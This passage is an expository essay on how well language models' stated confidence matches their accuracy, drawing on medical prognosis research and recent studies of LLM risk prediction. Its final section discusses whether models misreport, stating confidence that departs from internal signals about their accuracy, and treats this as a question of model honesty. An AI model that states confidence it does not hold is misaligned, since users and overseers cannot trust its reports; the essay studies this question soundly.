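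Using narrow groups takes a lot of data. Manggala and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 graded answers for each range of confidence within a group. With five ranges, that means 250 answers per group, or 2,000 for 8 groups and 16,000 for 64. Even with 50 answers, if 80% are right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. To reduce the data needed, Manggala and colleagues also developed a version of their method that first fits a correction to data from several groups together and then adjusts it within each one. Across five sets of questions, they report that their methods improved calibration within groups by around 10 to 40%.

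QA-calibration applies only to the chosen groups. A model that is calibrated within every topic may still be overconfident about recent events or questions in Welsh. Automatically formed groups also have no names, so a lawyer can't easily tell which groups contain her questions.

### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Grouping questions by difficulty is especially important, but difficulty is hard to measure without relying on someone's opinion. Michael and colleagues could calculate it in LifeEval, their test that varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Models guess a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the best possible guess's probability of being right, and a question's difficulty is 100% minus that probability.

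The 11 models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident by 24.6 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 11.5 points on the easiest. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

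Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed as reasoning models with six chat models.

| Average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

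The two groups guessed almost equally well, so the difference is mainly in their confidence. The last row would be 1 for a model that guessed as well as possible but never changed its confidence. Claude Haiku 3 had 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.053.

Some of the reasoning models had an advantage because they apparently remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for specific table values. It found strong evidence of recall in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in fewer than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On questions where the two Claude models showed no sign of knowing the tables, their ECEs were 0.037 and 0.071, so memory doesn't explain the whole gap between reasoning and chat models. But the gap is not always large, since GPT-4o, a chat model, had an ECE of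 0.084 on questions where it showed no such sign. These figures are for an earlier generation of models, from 2024 and 2025.

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. Confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. This can happen even to a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with an 80% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The model correctly identifies whether a question is easy or hard 75% of the time. It is then right on 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the questions that look easy and 35% of those that look hard, and it states exactly these percentages as its confidence.

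On the easy questions, the model's average confidence is 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%, so it looks underconfident by 22.5 points. On the hard ones, its average confidence is 42.5%, so it looks overconfident by 22.5 points. This happens because the tester sorted the questions by a property the model could only partly detect. Sorting patients by how long they lived has a similar effect, making doctors look too pessimistic about those who lived longest and too optimistic about those who died soonest.

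This innocent explanation fits LifeEval less well because each question states the range, so a model doesn't have to guess whether it must be right to within 1 year or 20. The chat models' small adjustments therefore look like a failure to use information they had. That failure can be described as noise, but this doesn't excuse it. Noise alone also doesn't explain why average confidence across all the LifeEval questions was too high.

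### "Models are overconfident" depends on the questions

Michael and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary question sets. Across the whole study, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, which supports the usual conclusion that models are overconfident. The pattern is less simple when the sets are considered separately. The table shows confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models.

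| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | −5 | −5 | −15 |
| Reading comprehension | −14 | −16 | −22 |
| True-or-false trivia | +8 | +8 | −3 |
| Law school logic | +50 | +26 | −15 |

GPT-4o was underconfident in reading and extremely overconfident in logic. The two sets used the same format, in which the model divided 100% among the answer options, so the format doesn't explain the reversal. Accuracy probably does. GPT-4o got 93% of the reading questions right but only 36% of the logic questions. On the same logic questions, o3 was 97% accurate and underconfident. (Only 86 logic questions remained after exclusions.)

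A tester could produce almost any average result by changing the mix of questions. In LifeEval, a test made up only of 1-year questions would show severe overconfidence, and one made up only of 20-year questions would show clear underconfidence. With 32% 1-year questions and 68% 20-year questions, average confidence would equal average accuracy. A finding such as "this model is overconfident by 9 points" therefore applies only to the model and questions tested. A new model may look less overconfident than its predecessor only because the same questions are easier for it.

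### How medicine tests a model in several places

Clinical researchers face the same problem in external validation, when they test a prediction model on new patients. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that researchers should first identify the population and setting in which people will use the model, and only then look for matching data. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Good results in Manchester would be of limited value to a London hospital, and a study in Australia and New Zealand would offer little evidence for either city. Sperrin and colleagues therefore conclude that a model can only be called "validated" for a particular population and setting.

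Researchers often don't describe the population a clinical prediction model is intended for. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies left this out. In one case, researchers applied a model from specialist hospitals to patients in ordinary hospital care, where the outcome was less common, and the model severely overestimated the risk.

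Testing a model at several sites shows how much its performance varies. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with covid-19 and was tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) was 0.65, so the model predicted too many deaths on average. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the ratio in a new group of patients, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model might predict anywhere from about half to about four times as many deaths as occurred.

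How well a model ranks patients by risk can also vary between studies. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* tested one model for patients with a type of brain haemorrhage in many separate studies and found AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84. A researcher with only one of those studies could have concluded that the model was almost useless or very good, depending on the study.

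Different question sets can be treated like the different hospitals in a prognosis study. On Michael and colleagues' six sets, GPT-4o was overconfident by about 11 points on average, but the results ranged from 14 points of underconfidence to 50 points of overconfidence. If the six were a random sample of the sets a user might encounter, the 95% prediction interval for a seventh would run from about 50 points of underconfidence to more than 70 points of overconfidence. The average is therefore almost no help in predicting how overconfident or underconfident GPT-4o would be on a new kind of question.

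Adding more questions from the same source doesn't solve this. Höltgen calculates that if a forecaster's percentages are off by 20 points on average in some population, at most about 0.4% of random samples of 500 cases from that population would show an error below 5 points. This result applies only if the sample is drawn at random from the cases that matter, and 500 trivia questions are not a random sample of what a law firm asks.

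Subgroup results can partly make up for this difference, which Sperrin and colleagues call a validation gap. They suggest weighting the results so that they better reflect the intended population. Suppose 70% of a firm's questions concern law and 10% concern each of the other topics in the invented test. The model's expected accuracy is then 0.7 × 68.5% + 0.1 × (91.5% + 88% + 72%) = 73.1%. Its average confidence is still 80%, so the firm should expect about 7 points of overconfidence, although the test's overall results showed none. This assumes the firm's legal questions resemble those in the test.

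Even good studies often omit subgroup results. PiPS2 recruited patients from community teams, hospital teams and inpatient units, but *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* compares average probabilities with actual survival only for all patients together. Doctors might have been too hopeful in one setting and too gloomy in another. The London care records showed such a difference between cancer and heart patients.

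Calibration can also deteriorate over time. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of death after heart surgery of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 its average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Its discrimination, or how well it ranked patients by risk, did not steadily decline. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration usually varies more between places and times than discrimination does, so a tester who can't recheck both should recheck calibration first.

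### Asking one question many times

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics seems ideally suited to language models. A tester can treat 50 replies to the same question as the class, which is impossible with patients, and compare the model's stated confidence with its success rate on that question.

This success rate is the chance that someone who asks the question once gets a right answer, because they receive, in effect, one of those replies at random. A system that has to decide in advance whether to send the question to a stronger model would ideally use this rate.

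A model's success rate over repeated answers to a single question is a poor standard for judging how well the model assesses itself, because it depends on facts the model may have no way of knowing. Suppose a model answers ten similar history questions and gives the same answer to each question every time. Seven of the answers are right and three are wrong, so its success rate is 100% on seven questions and 0% on three. If the model has no information that distinguishes the two groups, the best confidence it can state is 70% for all ten, which is perfectly calibrated across the ten questions. Measured against the success rate on each question, that confidence is off by 30 percentage points on seven questions and 70 on three, for an average error of 42 points. To avoid that error, the model would have to know which of its answers were wrong, and then it would presumably not give them.

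The success rate also depends on temperature, a setting testers use to control how randomly the model chooses its words. At temperature 0, which Michael and colleagues used for every model except o3, repeated replies are nearly identical, so almost every question has a success rate of 0% or 100%. A higher temperature makes the replies vary and moves many of these rates towards the middle, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

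When replies do vary, confidence in a particular answer should reflect how likely that answer is to be correct, rather than the overall success rate. If 35 replies name the correct city and 15 name a wrong one, a model that recognised the difference would give high confidence to the 35 and low confidence to the 15. Stating 70% every time would match the success rate but would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

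For testing confidence, Reichenbach's rule of choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics therefore needs an extra condition, which is that the forecaster could recognise the class before learning the outcome. Questions about tax law and questions that demand an exact date meet this condition. The class of questions a model always gets wrong does not, because it is defined by the outcomes.

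### Choosing and declaring the class in advance

A tester who examines 20 groups after seeing the results should expect about one of them to show a significant calibration error by chance, even if the model is perfectly calibrated in all of them. The tester may also be tempted to report only the groups that support a favoured conclusion. The tester therefore has to settle the following rules before any model answers a question.

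1. Describe who will use the confidence, what they will ask and what they will do with the number. Then collect questions that match, ideally a random sample of real ones.
2. Choose a few groups that differ in their stakes or probable difficulty. Define them by features of the question, never by whether the tested model got it right.
3. Set a minimum size for each group and merge any that fall short. With 80% accuracy, 100 answers give a margin of error of about 8 points for a group's accuracy, and 400 give about 4.
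4. Take the questions in each group from several sources, and report how much the results vary between sources as well as the average.
5. Publish confidence and accuracy for every group, along with its share of the test, so that users with a different question mix can reweight the results.
6. Count each question once. Use repeated replies to measure how consistent the model is.
7. Record the model version and the date, and repeat the test when the model or its users change.

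Prompts that ask for forecasts about people or outside events also need to name the population. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked models about individuals in US census data, for example whether a person earned more than $50,000. They told the models that the person had taken part in a survey of US residents in 2018. Without this information, a model has to guess the country and year, and no single percentage can be right for every country and year.

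A law firm's declaration might specify 400 questions on employment law and 400 on tax, drawn at random from those its staff asked at four offices in October 2026. The model would answer each question once, and calibration would be reported separately for each subject. These results would give the firm no grounds for trusting the model's percentages on criminal law.

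## Language models asked to make medical prognoses

In most tests of stated confidence, a language model rates its own answers. Some researchers have instead given language models patients' records and asked them to estimate the chance of death or of a complication, as doctors do. Doctors, statistical models and language models can then forecast the same events.

### Survival curves for 23,000 cancer patients

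Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, at Microsoft Research and the American hospital network Providence. Their method, Survprompt, turns a patient's record into a short description of the patient's age, cancer stage, spread, treatment and gene mutations. The researchers then ask GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, for the probability that the patient will be alive at half-year intervals up to ten years, and calculate an expected survival time from these probabilities.

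The researchers tested the language model on 5,010 patients from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and 18,208 from Providence, with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. For comparison, they used random survival forests, statistical models that combine many decision trees. They trained the forests on other patients in the same cohort with the same cancer, but the language model had no such training.

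The main measure was the average error in years. Many patients' survival times were censored, so the researchers substituted an estimated date of death based on how long the training patients lived. They measured ranking with the c-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. Among pairs of patients where it is known who died first, it is the share in which that patient had the higher predicted risk. A pair counts if one patient died after a year and the other was still alive after three, but not if observation of one ended after a year and the other died after three, because then nobody knows who died first.

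| Patients | Error, language model | Error, forest | c-index, language model | c-index, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Lung cancer, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung cancer, Providence | 4.70 years | 4.32 years | 0.71 | 0.75 |

For prostate cancer, the language model had the smaller error but was worse at ranking patients. This can happen because a forecaster who predicts the average survival for every patient may have a fairly small error but can't rank them.

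The smaller error is also weak evidence. Only 35% of these prostate patients had died, and the average recorded time to death or the end of observation was 3.1 years. An average error of more than five years must therefore come largely from the estimated dates of death. The ranking result is more reliable, because the forests had a higher c-index for every cancer in both cohorts. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call the language model's ranking poor. That seems a little harsh for lung cancer, where it scored 0.72 against the forest's 0.76. In MSK-CHORD, both methods reached 0.70 for lung cancer using only stage and progression. Adding the remaining information raised the forest's score by 0.06 but the language model's by only 0.02.

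The language model increasingly underestimated survival at longer horizons for nearly all the cancers. Hospice studies found the opposite error in doctors. The prompt explains part of the underestimation, because it limited forecasts to ten years, and such a forecast can't produce an expected survival of fifteen. But the model's average survival curves fell below the real ones well before that limit, after about three years in MSK-CHORD and five at Providence. The model may have learned from older medical texts, written before newer drugs prolonged survival.

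D-calibration tests whether the survival curves as a whole are right. For each patient who died, the tester looks up the survival probability the patient's curve gave for the date of death. If the curves are correct, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so about a tenth of patients die while their curve is still above 90%, another tenth while it is between 80 and 90%, and so on. A p-value below 0.05 means that correct curves would produce a spread at least this uneven less than 5% of the time.

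The language model failed this test in all ten groups, with p-values of 0.01 or less. In their discussion, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues describe it as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence. That must be a mistake, because their supplementary table gives p-values below 0.001 for both. The forests passed in all five MSK-CHORD groups and for pancreatic cancer at Providence. These six groups had 622 to 1,562 test patients, while the four in which the forests failed had 2,354 to 9,280. Because the test detects smaller errors in larger samples, the forests' curves may not have been much worse in those four groups. Sample size doesn't explain the language model's failures, since it failed even with 622 patients.

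### A more cautious threshold than two specialists

No doctors took part in that study. Earlier comparisons with doctors mostly used models that are now old. According to the review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.82 for predicting which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube, comparable to specialists and higher than other doctors' 0.66.

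A more recent study from a Turkish hospital, *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two experienced intensive care specialists. The patients had bleeding around the brain, and some such patients develop a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain between 3 and 14 days later. The model and the specialists estimated the risk of this complication from the first day's data, and again after adding data from days 3 and 5. The main analysis covered 201 patients, 60 of whom developed the complication.

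The specialists' AUROCs ranged from 0.712 to 0.764. The table shows the model's results. False reassurance means the model gave a low-risk rating to a patient who later had the complication.

| Data from | AUROC | AUROC with four risk ranges | AUROC without early cases | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.666 | 0.706 | 7 of 60 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 3 of 60 |
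| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.724 | 0.710 | 2 of 60 |

One specialist falsely reassured 7 to 9 of the 60 patients and the other 10 to 14. The model falsely reassured fewer because it rated fewer patients as low-risk in general. Among patients who never had the complication, it gave a low rating in 30.5% of assessments, compared with about 53% for the specialists. The specialists could also have missed fewer cases by giving fewer low ratings, but this would have led to more unnecessary monitoring. The model and the specialists had similar net benefit.

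Ay and colleagues decided in advance to count the model as no worse than a specialist if they could rule out that its AUROC was more than 0.10 lower. That is a generous margin, and the model met it at all three stages. However, the model gave exact percentages while the specialists chose among four ranges, so the specialists' ratings had more ties. When the researchers sorted the model's percentages into the same four ranges, it no longer met the margin on day 1.

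The apparent improvement with more data is also doubtful. In 16 patients, the complication had already appeared by day 5, so the last forecast partly described something that had already happened. Without those patients, the model's AUROC hardly changed from one stage to the next.

The model's percentages were fairly well calibrated. The calibration slope was between 0.81 and 0.97. The intercept fell from −0.04 on day 1 to −0.35 with all the data, when the model overstated the odds of the complication by a factor of about 1.4.

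### The same patients with different prompts

In Kuo, Chen and colleagues' *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.3 Instant estimated the risk of death in hospital for 435 intensive care patients in Taiwan with bleeding in the brain. The researchers tried four prompts and compared the resulting estimates with those of a statistical model trained on similar patients. In the test group, 19.7% died. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

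| Method | AUROC | Patients given a risk of 50% or more | Share of these who died | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.874 | 54% | 35% | 86% |
| With example patients | 0.861 | 69% | 28% | 86% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 46% | 39% | 88% |
| With examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 44% | 40% | 74% |
| Trained statistical model | 0.913 | 15% | 75% | 16% |

The prompts made almost no difference to the ranking, but they changed how many patients the model gave a more than 50% chance of dying. A hospital using a 50% threshold would classify 44% of its patients as high-risk with one prompt and 69% with another.

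The figures reported by Kuo and colleagues show miscalibration, although they caution that they did no formal calibration analysis and so have no direct evidence of it. If the stated risks were right, at least half of the patients given a risk of 50% or more would have died, but with every prompt, 40% or fewer did. When the prompt included example patients, 69% of patients were given a risk of 50% or more, so the average stated risk must have been at least about 35%.

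The best thresholds also indicate that the language model was poorly calibrated. Kuo and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. If *π* is the overall death rate, lowering the threshold to include one more patient with a true risk *r* raises expected sensitivity in proportion to *r*/*π* and lowers expected specificity in proportion to (1 − *r*)/(1 − *π*). The gain and loss are equal when *r* = *π*, so a calibrated model's best threshold would be close to the overall death rate, about 20% here. The statistical model's best threshold was 16%, but the language model's was between 74% and 88%.

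(The researchers ran each prompt only once, with all 435 patients in a single batch. Some of the differences between prompts may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.)

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) separated the effects of wording and examples more carefully. It tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,666 records of patients with 11 types of cancer. The task was to predict death within 90 days of leaving hospital, which happened in 16.1% of cases. The study used the model's internal probability for the answer that meant death as the predicted risk, so stated percentages might behave differently.

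| Prompt | Predicted to die | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 69% | 46.9% | 0.828 |
| Different wording | 36% | 75.1% | 0.858 |
| Different wording, five random example patients | 18% | 82.7% | 0.809 |
| Different wording, five similar example patients | 18% | 82.8% | 0.818 |

With the examples, the model's accuracy improved greatly, but it ranked patients less well. It became more accurate simply because it predicted death less often. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time. Without examples, a threshold fitted to other patients raised accuracy to 86.5%. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also ranked patients less well with examples.

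Zhan and colleagues found that the model predicted death more often when more of the example patients had died. This probably explains why examples had opposite effects in the two studies. In Zhan and colleagues' study, most of the example patients had survived, and the model predicted death less often when given examples. In the Taiwanese study, every example patient had died, and the share of patients with a stated risk of 50% or more rose from 54% to 69%. A tester who includes examples should therefore report how many of the example patients had the event.

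### A few favourite percentages

Models tend to reuse the same few numbers when estimating medical risks, as they do when stating confidence in quiz answers. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, with reasoning switched off, to estimate the risk of death in hospital for 3,228 intensive care patients. Seven values covered 75.3% of the estimates from gpt-oss-120b and 86.5% of those from Qwen3-14B. The most common value accounted for about a third of each model's estimates, which left many patients tied.

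The models' internal probabilities were much more varied, with 1,375 distinct values for gpt-oss-120b, but this advantage disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The reasoning often ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which largely settled the answer. For gpt-oss-120b, the internal probability of the chosen answer was then at least 99.98% for every patient. Jang and colleagues also tried repeating the yes-or-no question and using the share of "yes" answers as the risk. This method needed about 30 replies per patient to rank patients better than a single stated percentage did.

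### Errors in both directions

Survprompt underestimated long survival, but other studies found that models overestimated survival. In *Evaluation of AI-Derived Survival Estimates Against Real-World Outcomes*, Atalah and Gümüş (2026) entered the records of 146 patients with advanced small cell lung cancer into a system built on a language model. The predicted median survival was 13.2 months, and the actual median was 10.97. One possible reason is that published survival figures often come from clinical trials, which tend to enrol fitter patients.

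*Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4.5, as of March 2025, with oncologists in Nottingham at predicting how long 100 patients with cancer pressing on the spinal cord would survive. They chose between less than 6 months, 6 to 12 months, and more than 12 months. ChatGPT answered twice, first from the medical literature and then by calculating the Tokuhashi score, a points system that surgeons also used. The counts below come from the published table, which covers 99 patients.

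| Method | Right | Too long | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 47 | 42 | 10 |
| ChatGPT, from the literature | 36 | 44 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, with the score | 53 | 19 | 27 |
| Surgeons, with the score | 49 | 17 | 33 |

The same model's predictions were too optimistic with one method and slightly too pessimistic with the other. The score predates many current cancer drugs, which may be why its estimates were short. The oncologists had more information about treatment plans than ChatGPT had, so the comparison does not measure judgment alone.

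Always naming the most likely category can't explain the apparent optimism in this study, though in PiPS2 it would have made a forecaster seem optimistic without being so. Of the 100 patients, 56 died within six months, so a forecaster who knew only that figure would choose the shortest category every time and never overestimate survival. This forecaster would be right 56% of the time, more often than any of the four methods. The oncologists chose the shortest category for only 21 patients, and ChatGPT, working from the literature, chose it for 23.

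In acute hospital care, the models' errors more often point towards death. Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, compared forecasts from four systems with the outcomes of 100 patients in Athens. Three of the four expected outcomes worse than those that followed. The free and paid versions of ChatGPT both ran GPT-5.5 Instant, yet the free version wrongly predicted a critical outcome for 11% of the patients who had none, and the paid version for 53%. (The published percentages imply that only 12 patients had a critical outcome, so the systems' success at spotting those is very uncertain.)

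The older GPT-4o was even more pessimistic in Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues' *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (2026). The researchers used 1,354 records of intensive care patients with kidney failure, about half of whom died in hospital. GPT-4o correctly identified 93% of the deaths but only 13% of the survivors. The survivors it misclassified had notes that were often full of alarming terms and, on average, about twice as long as the notes of those it classified correctly. The wording of the prompt partly explains the pessimism. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer "yes" if the patient was "at risk of in-hospital death", which is true of nearly everyone in intensive care, including most of those who survive.

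These results don't show whether language models are generally more or less optimistic than doctors. Of the studies here, only the Nottingham study compares whether models and doctors overestimate or underestimate survival for the same patients, and it is small.

### Risk of an event and confidence in an answer

A model that estimates a patient's risk well may still be bad at recognising its own mistakes. It could have learned from medical texts roughly how many such patients die, without being able to tell whether its answer to a tax question is right.

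Ay and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Thinking for both kinds of number, the probability of the complication and its confidence in that estimate. The probability ranked patients moderately well, but the confidence was almost useless. It averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. It was also less stable. When the researchers repeated the questions for 20 patients, agreement between runs was 0.97 for the probability and 0.53 for the confidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect. (With the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even simple predictions could be unstable. In *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy*, three identical questions about a patient's survival produced conflicting answers in 18 to 30% of cases.)

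If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of a complication and adds that it is 74% confident in that estimate, it isn't clear what the 74% should match. The 30% already expresses uncertainty about whether the complication will occur, and the patient's outcome can't show whether the 74% was right. To check the 74%, a tester first has to define an event it refers to, such as the complication rate among similar patients being between 20 and 40%.

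A tester can convert a stated risk of death, *p*, into confidence in an answer. The implied answer is "dies" when *p* is above 50% and "survives" when it is below, and the confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. But this conversion hides whether the model overestimated or underestimated the risk.

| Stated risk of death for every patient | Implied answer | Confidence | Accuracy | Apparent error |
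|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Survives | 70% | 80% | 10 points underconfident |
| 70% | Dies | 70% | 20% | 50 points overconfident |
| 10% | Survives | 90% | 80% | 10 points overconfident |

The first two forecasters are both too pessimistic, but one looks underconfident and the other overconfident. The third is too optimistic and also looks overconfident. To tell whether a model is too optimistic or too pessimistic, a tester therefore has to compare its stated risk of death directly with the share of patients who died.

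## What doctors' optimism implies for tests of model honesty

A calibration test can show that a forecaster's percentages were wrong, but not why. Imagine three doctors who each tell 100 patients that they have an 85% chance of living six months. In each group, 70 patients live that long. The first doctor misread the medical evidence and could as easily have been too pessimistic. The second wanted her patients to live so badly that she gave too much weight to hopeful signs. The third thought the chance was 70% but said 85% to spare his patients' feelings.

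All three doctors have an O:E ratio of 0.82 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15, but one misjudges, one is overoptimistic, and one misreports, which means stating something other than what one believes. Only misreporting is dishonest in the ordinary sense, so anyone who takes a poor calibration score as a sign of dishonesty will wrongly accuse two of these doctors.

The usual test of a language model makes these faults even harder to separate. The predicted event is always that the model's answer is right, which is also what the user hopes for, so overconfidence and overoptimism look the same. To detect misreporting, the tester would need a second measurement to compare with the stated confidence, but most tests record only one number per answer.

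### What doctors thought and what they would say

*Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001) reports such a second measurement with doctors. The study used the 326 cancer patients, cared for by 258 doctors, from the 1996 phone survey of Chicago hospice referrals. Each doctor first gave the researchers a best estimate of how long the patient had to live. Twenty questions and about two minutes later, the doctor said what estimate they would give if the patient or family insisted on one.

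Doctors gave the researchers an estimate for 300 patients.

| What the doctor would tell the patient | Patients | Share | Mean estimate given to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same estimate | 111 | 37% | 117 days |
| A longer one | 85 | 28% | 81 days |
| A shorter one | 36 | 12% | 128 days |
| No estimate | 68 | 23% | 92 days |

The longer estimates added a median of 31 days, and the shorter ones took off a median of 19. But misreporting accounts for only a small part of the total error. The patients' median survival was 26 days, the doctors' median private estimate was 75 days, and the median estimate they would have passed on was 90 days. About 49 of the 64 excess days were therefore already in what the doctors privately thought. (The split is approximate, because the 90 days cover only the 232 patients who would have received an estimate.)

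Some of the differences between the two answers may be accidental. Lamont and Christakis acknowledge that doctors could have forgotten their first answer, though they consider this unlikely after two minutes. Accidental differences should make the second answer longer about as often as shorter, in which case they could explain at most 72 of the 121 differing estimates, leaving at least 49 patients (16% of the 300) whose doctors would probably have given them a deliberately hopeful figure. The survey also recorded only what doctors said they would do, not what they told anyone.

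Doctors who would give no estimate may have doubted it rather than been hiding it. Those with less than 50% confidence in their estimate had over four times the odds of preferring to say nothing rather than repeat it to the patient. In an accompanying editorial, *Truth in the Most Optimistic Way*, Ubel (2001) points out that the survey asked doctors to assume a typical course of illness, so a doctor could answer and still doubt that the number applied to a particular patient. Ubel stopped giving specific predictions after learning about a colleague who had told a man he had six months to live. The man phoned every year for seven years to say that he was still alive. Ubel now tells patients something vague but honest, like "months, not years".

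### Internal signals and stated confidence

Researchers can look inside a language model for a second measurement. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple formula, known as a linear probe, to predict something from them.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, one probe explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model solved new questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations, so the model contained information about its chances of success that its stated confidence mostly did not reflect.

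Miao and Ungar then adjusted the activations for each question to bring the stated confidence closer to the accuracy probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They conclude that the models contain information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence fails to reflect.

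They also found that when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy pointed in opposite directions. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the published prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers that a model had rated highly, substituted the right answer, and selected the cases in which the model's preference for high ratings fell sharply. They compared the model's activations for the wrong and right answers and traced the inflated ratings to a network of less than 0.6% of the model's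 connections. Removing this network eliminated 74 to 79% of the models' preference for high over low ratings. The network responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right.

Weakening ten components of this network improved calibration. For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of factual questions, a moderate adjustment lowered the ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. A stronger adjustment lowered the ECE further, to 0.020, but the Brier score rose to 0.161. It probably made the ratings more alike, so they matched the average accuracy better but separated right from wrong answers less well.

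Stated confidence helps predict what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded each model's token confidence (its internal probability for the chosen option) and its stated confidence, and later repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. Each measure helped predict, independently of the other, which questions a model would skip, even though stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right from wrong answers.

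A model's stated confidence can therefore be consistent with its behaviour and still be a poor guide to its accuracy. Much the same goes for the abstentions. When GPT-4o had to answer everything, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. It would probably have answered about 60% of the skipped questions correctly. (The prompt encouraged abstaining by warning that some questions might have no right answer, though all of them did.)

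### Whether an internal signal is a belief

An internal signal of 40% and a stated confidence of 95% don't necessarily mean that the model believes one thing and reports another, because information inside a system may not be a belief. A researcher might be able to predict a doctor's errors from her pulse, but the prediction would not be the doctor's opinion. A probe also learns from graded answers which activations accompany success, so it may extract information that the model doesn't use.

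The probe may also detect mainly the question's difficulty, which is often obvious from the text of a mathematics problem. Kumaran and colleagues used factual questions, whose difficulty is harder to see. Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, which is weak evidence that models can generally detect their own errors.

One reply is that some of these signals guide action, as beliefs do. Kumaran and colleagues shifted Gemma's activations along a direction associated with confidence, and its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. But they had defined that direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where it barely did, so moving along it was almost certain to affect abstention. The more persuasive evidence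 is that confidence recorded before the model had the option to abstain predicted its later abstentions. Even so, Kumaran and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with self-evaluation.

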